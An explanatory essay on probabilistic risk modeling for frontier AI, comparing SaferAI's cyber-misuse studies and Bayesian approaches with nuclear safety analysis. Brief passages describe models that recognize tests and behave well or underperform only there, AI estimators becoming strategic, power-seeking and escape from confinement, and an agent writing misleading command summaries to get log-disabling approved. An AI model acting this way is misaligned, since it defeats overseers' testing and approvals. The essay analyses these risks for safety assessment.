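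The same arithmetic can show how much a safeguard reduces harm and whether that is enough, which a capability threshold can't do. Suppose a safeguard keeps AI away from 80 percent of the actors, chosen at random. Three of the 15 still have it, and they cause 3 × 8 × 0.04 × $2.5 million, or $2.4 million of harm a year. Of the other 12, eight belong to the original ten and attack without AI, causing 8 × 5 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $1.6 million. The remaining four give up. The total falls from $12 million to $4 million, which is good enough if the risk threshold is $5 million but not if it is $3 million.

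The hardest step is linking benchmarks to the factors. Experts estimate what a factor's value would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and they repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Analysts can then use a new model's benchmark results to look up the estimate without gathering the experts again.

Each answer includes a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. A computer draws random values from these ranges many times, as in the Reactor Safety Study, and each draw uses the same expert's answers for all the factors. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces some very high totals, which would mostly disappear if the program mixed experts within a draw.

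Murray and colleagues simplify their model by treating the number of actors as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers. They also leave out the "leak" term that such models normally include for unlisted causes, which amounts to assuming that the list is complete. The term serves much the same purpose as the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for nuclear risk.

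They tested their review process by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one scenario.

### The cyber study

In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. They started with combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, then dropped those that were unrealistic or nearly identical. They also dropped those where they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine aren't a neutral sample of cybercrime.

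One scenario concerns ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The baseline is 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of harm per success, which comes to roughly $102 million of harm a year. The authors checked this against outside data. Their figures imply that these groups, which have about 100 members in all, receive about $20 million a year in ransom payments. If the roughly 3,000 people they think are in this business earn similar amounts, total payments would be about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis put the worldwide total for 2024 at $813 million. This rough check would be impossible if the assessment had only called the risk "high".

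The ransomware scenario was also the only one that human experts assessed for uplift. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached agreed to take part in a Delphi study, a form of expert elicitation in which participants make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each person had to make about 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from five simulated experts, each a copy of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large.

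The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks used. At the first level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and invoice fraud had the largest relative increase. At the second level, the estimates were significantly higher still. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest.

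The size of these effects is very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely number of groups rose from the baseline of 10 to about 12 with the AI of October 2025, and to about 18 with the hypothetical model. But their 90 percent ranges, about 4 to 58 and 5 to 64 respectively, were far wider than the difference between the two estimates.

The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues think part of the drop came from the estimation procedure. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off unlikely but very costly outcomes and lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

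Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to strengthen first. The Lewis Committee reached much the same view of the Reactor Safety Study.

The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because determined users could get around the safeguards of the time. It notes that analysts could add a fifth factor for the chance of getting access. Without that factor, the study doesn't estimate how much any developer's safeguards help, although the method could. The main complaint about capability thresholds was that they don't estimate this either.

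### Comparing risk with a threshold

Another proposal uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare this proposal with SaferAI's approach. Its authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so it is more an insider account of the field than an outside review.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. SaferAI uses one too, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. Networks are also good for combining evidence, because analysts can use each new benchmark score, incident report or red-teaming result (from testers who try to provoke harmful behavior) to update every variable it bears on.

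An invented example shows how a network could estimate whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is highly capable at something dangerous. If it is, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk exceeds the threshold, and if it isn't, a 5 percent chance. Before any testing, the chance of exceeding the threshold is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

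The model then passes a test that highly capable models pass 90 percent of the time and others 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is highly capable rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

The chance that the risk exceeds the threshold is now about 24 percent. If the model passes a second, equally informative test, that chance rises to about 36 percent, but only if the tests are independent once the model's capability is known. If the tests share most of their tasks, the second pass raises the chance only a little. An analyst can represent this overlap with an arrow between the two tests, whereas someone reading two separate scores could easily count the same evidence twice.

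A regulator would still have to decide what to do about a 24 percent chance that a model is over the limit. The threshold therefore needs two numbers, a level of risk and a tolerable probability of exceeding it. Jackson and colleagues also warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them.

### What the rules require and what developers do

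The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, asks signatories with the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modeling methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define them. They found no consensus in 2026 on what the state of the art is. California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and the commitments that 16 developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit also call for risk assessment but leave most of the method open.

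Developers' own frameworks had not adopted this approach by late 2025. According to Murray and colleagues, these frameworks set thresholds for what models can do rather than for the resulting risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A risk estimate could serve as evidence in such an argument, and some researchers have proposed attaching a probability to each claim. But small doubts accumulate. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99 percent certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90 percent.

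## The objection that AI failures are too new, adversarial and poorly understood

PRA assumes that analysts can list the ways a system could fail, that the system won't behave differently because they are studying it, and that they can defend a probability for each step. These assumptions never fully held for reactors, and critics think they hold much less well for frontier AI. Proponents partly agree. Jackson and colleagues, who want more risk modeling, write that established methods have "limited utility" for frontier AI, because engineers can specify and bound a reactor's failures but not a general-purpose system's.

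### Listing the scenarios

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. The total includes the scenarios that analysts missed:

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk ≥ listed risk

A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 500, the model is over the limit, and any missed scenario makes matters worse. If they add up to 1 in 5,000, the model is under the limit only if the missed scenarios add less than 1 in 1,250. The regulator would need some reason to think that the analysts hadn't missed four times as much risk as they found. (Even the bad news depends on the analysts not having overestimated the scenarios they listed.)

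Rasmussen's team had a reason to think their list of accident scenarios was long enough, since a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test of when a list of AI scenarios is long enough. Such lists are incomplete even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good taxonomies of attacks. For loss of control over an AI system, analysts have no past cases to start from.

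The SaferAI cyber study had this problem. Murray and colleagues often narrowed a scenario to make its estimates more accurate, which left more of cybercrime outside their nine models. Their method also works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet. If no amateurs currently attack the control systems of uranium processing plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. Analysts would have to estimate the new number of attackers from scratch. Murray and colleagues say a different approach is necessary for attacks that nobody has thought of.

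The proponents' best answer is the taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues, which makes assessors consider hazards they would otherwise skip and leaves a record of where they looked. This is better than listing whichever risks are currently famous, but it still gives only a lower bound on the total risk. Assessors pick the hazards that look most severe to them, so they can't extrapolate from those hazards to the total as a pollster can extrapolate from a random sample of a thousand people to a country. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories may steer assessors away from harms that are hard to imagine, and that their framework can't guarantee safety or fully address unknown unknowns. They recommend leaving a buffer for these, but the taxonomy doesn't indicate how large it should be.

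Two teams listing failure scenarios separately could roughly estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, so ten are missing. But people with similar training tend to miss the same things, which would make the estimate of 60 too low. The missing scenarios might also account for most of the risk.

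### Adversaries that adapt

The Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its risk estimates. AI assessors can't easily do the same, since deliberate misuse is much of what they want to assess.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to include deliberate attacks in a risk assessment, using event trees to rank biological agents by the risk of bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and questioned how the assessment represented terrorists. A chapter of the same work, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, explains that the trees treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that didn't depend on how much damage an attack would do.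 Real terrorists observe the defenses and pick attacks likely to achieve their aims. The Council's committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS objected that some of the committee's points, such as those on the scope of its assessments, were "far afield" from a review of methods.

In a hypothetical example, a defender can spend a budget on target A alone or split it between targets A and B. In the event tree, the attacker has a 70 percent chance of choosing A, whatever the defender does.

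| Defense | Damage if A is the target | Damage if B is the target | Event tree's estimate | Damage if the attacker sees the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Protect A only | 20 | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| Split the budget | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Splitting the budget between A and B is better than protecting only A, because an attacker who sees that only A is protected will switch to B. The event tree gives the wrong total and also leads to the wrong defense, which is to protect only A.

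The committee proposed three alternatives. One was a decision tree in which the terrorist always takes the branch with the highest expected damage, and another used game theory. The third was an optimization in three stages. The defender chooses defenses *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever measures *m* the earlier spending made possible:

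min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − reduction(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

This is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears. If the attacker wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. A regulator might welcome such an upper bound, although it covers only the attacks in the model. The committee also wanted DHS to drop the part of the tree that estimated how often terrorists would attack. Without that part, the model can compare defenses but can't produce a yearly risk to set against a threshold.

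The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that game theory depends on what analysts know about an adversary's knowledge, aims and resources. Adversarial risk analysis is a newer method that also represents uncertainty about the opponent's choices. It suits a small number of actors whose goals are fairly well known, and would be hard to use on opportunistic terrorists. Most cybercriminals are probably more like the opportunists. The 2023 report also lists PRA among the usable methods and says that DHS has applied it to nuclear terrorism, so the earlier criticism didn't persuade everyone to abandon it.

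SaferAI's cyber models are mostly static, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't represent how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Criminals also change their methods. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly only steals it. A model of last year's attack may therefore need replacing even if its estimates were accurate.

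The AI system may also adapt. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and point out that an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the fault tree. By late 2026 there was also evidence that frontier models sometimes recognize tests. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will observe a rate of 1 in 1,000, and running more tests will make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

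Assessors can partly avoid predicting what a model would choose to do by asking what it can do. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors assign a low likelihood to a scenario when evidence shows that the system lacks an ability the scenario requires. This reasoning works well for weak systems, but it becomes less reliable as systems improve, because fewer abilities are clearly missing and a model that recognizes a test could underperform on it.

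### Where the probabilities come from

Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates for valves from coal-fired power stations, but cybercrime has no comparable records. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little and mostly about their successes, that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and that sources give widely different values for the same statistic. Jackson and colleagues add that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI, researchers will also no longer be able to estimate the baseline without AI from new attack data, and will need experiments that compare attackers with and without it. They can run these experiments with novices, but not with foreign intelligence services.

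Experts have to fill the gaps, and Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry relies on expert elicitation too. But the NUREG-1150 specialists estimated quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building fails, and they could draw on physics and engineering tests. An AI expert has to judge how a model's ability to solve a particular hacking puzzle would change the number of criminals.

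SaferAI used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as its key risk indicators. Once a model can solve every task in both, the method assigns the same risk to that model and to any stronger one. Analysts then need harder tasks and a new round of elicitation.

Another difficulty is that the probabilities depend on each other. A risk model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it succeeds 11 percent of the time when the steps are independent and 80 percent of the time when they succeed or fail together. Estimating the correlations would add more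 uncertain numbers, so the workshop participants saw a case for simpler risk models.

A further worry is that SaferAI uses simulated experts, so AI systems are estimating the risk from AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates may become biased, or even strategic, as the systems grow more capable. The existing results already give some reason for caution. The human experts became more uncertain as they considered more capable AI, as one would expect, but the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. Further rounds of discussion didn't improve the simulated estimates either. Murray and colleagues suspect that the simulated experts were too similar to each other. Still, human experts also disagree widely, and nobody knows the true values, so neither group's accuracy can be checked.

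The nuclear industry has a smaller version of this problem with software. As plants replaced analog controls with digital ones, analysts needed failure probabilities for software, and they have long struggled to agree on how to estimate them. Software fails when an input exposes a design mistake, not because it wears out like a pump. Every identical copy has the same mistake, so a backup running the same program doesn't protect against it. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Changing the program can invalidate those tests. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that AI is harder still to assess, because a neural network doesn't divide neatly into modules with known functions, and developers keep changing it.

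### A number for losing control

A bow-tie analysis from June 2026 estimated the chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. A bow-tie diagram puts the feared event in the middle, with a fault tree leading to it and an event tree leading away from it. This one has six threats, such as power-seeking by AI systems, each with two or three barriers. The calculation multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the six results. The total is 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

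That range looks remarkably precise for such a question, and its inputs are weakly sourced. The analysis puts the chance that confinement fails to hold an AI system at 50 to 70 percent, a figure inferred from online discussions of whether an AI could talk its way out. The notes for many other barriers likewise give no direct source for their figures. The analysis also presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, but several of its threat probabilities draw on published estimates of the overall risk from AI, so the agreement is little independent evidence.

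The range is narrow mostly because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. Setting every threat and barrier to the low end of its range gives about 4 percent, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30 percent. The simulation also treats the same alignment techniques as three independent barriers against three different threats, where a nuclear analyst would look for a common-cause failure.

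The analysis also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale after a loss of control, and concludes that mitigation would usually work. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Dividing by that probability gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. Because the analysis lists its inputs, a reader can find these problems quickly, which would be much harder if it gave only a risk of about 1 in 8.

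Proponents such as Wisakanto and colleagues similarly defend uncertain numbers in general, arguing that even a very rough probability of a global catastrophe can be enough to justify action. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model when nobody can check the whole. Analysts can vary an input to see whether it affects the result, or compare a predicted uplift with the result of a controlled trial. These checks can expose a bad estimate, but validating the overall risk estimate would mean waiting for enough of the catastrophes that the assessment is meant to help prevent.

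### Doing without the total

Some safety engineers would rather not calculate a probability. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems in which accidents can happen even though every part works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and look for control actions that could be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Analysts then ask what could lead to each unsafe action.

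Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's servers and an employee approves its commands. Approving a command that turns off the activity log would be unsafe, and the employee might do so because they see only the agent's summary of the command. The company can fix that by displaying the command itself, without estimating how often the agent writes misleading summaries. But STPA may find hundreds of unsafe actions in a large system, and it doesn't show by itself which matter most or when the remaining risk is low enough.

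In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West are more concerned with who decides what level of risk is low enough. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established safety methods with weaker ones of their own, and that the public should set acceptable levels of harm through democratic deliberation. They regard the thresholds that came out of nuclear risk analysis as a standard worth keeping, so their argument is not really an objection to PRA, but it does imply that a better calculation wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

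Some researchers would keep the models but limit their use. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk was too hard to estimate reliably. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that a lower bound on risk may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that setting a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound. Two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard higher.

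This is plausible when the errors are shared. If every estimate is ten times too high, the ranking of safeguards doesn't change. It is less plausible when a model leaves out something that affects one safeguard more than another. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different assumptions and having more confidence where they agree. But agreement is weak evidence if the models share a wrong assumption. In the example of the two targets, every event tree that gives A more than a one in three chance of being the target favors protecting A alone. A hundred such trees could agree on this and still be wrong about an attacker who can see the defenses.
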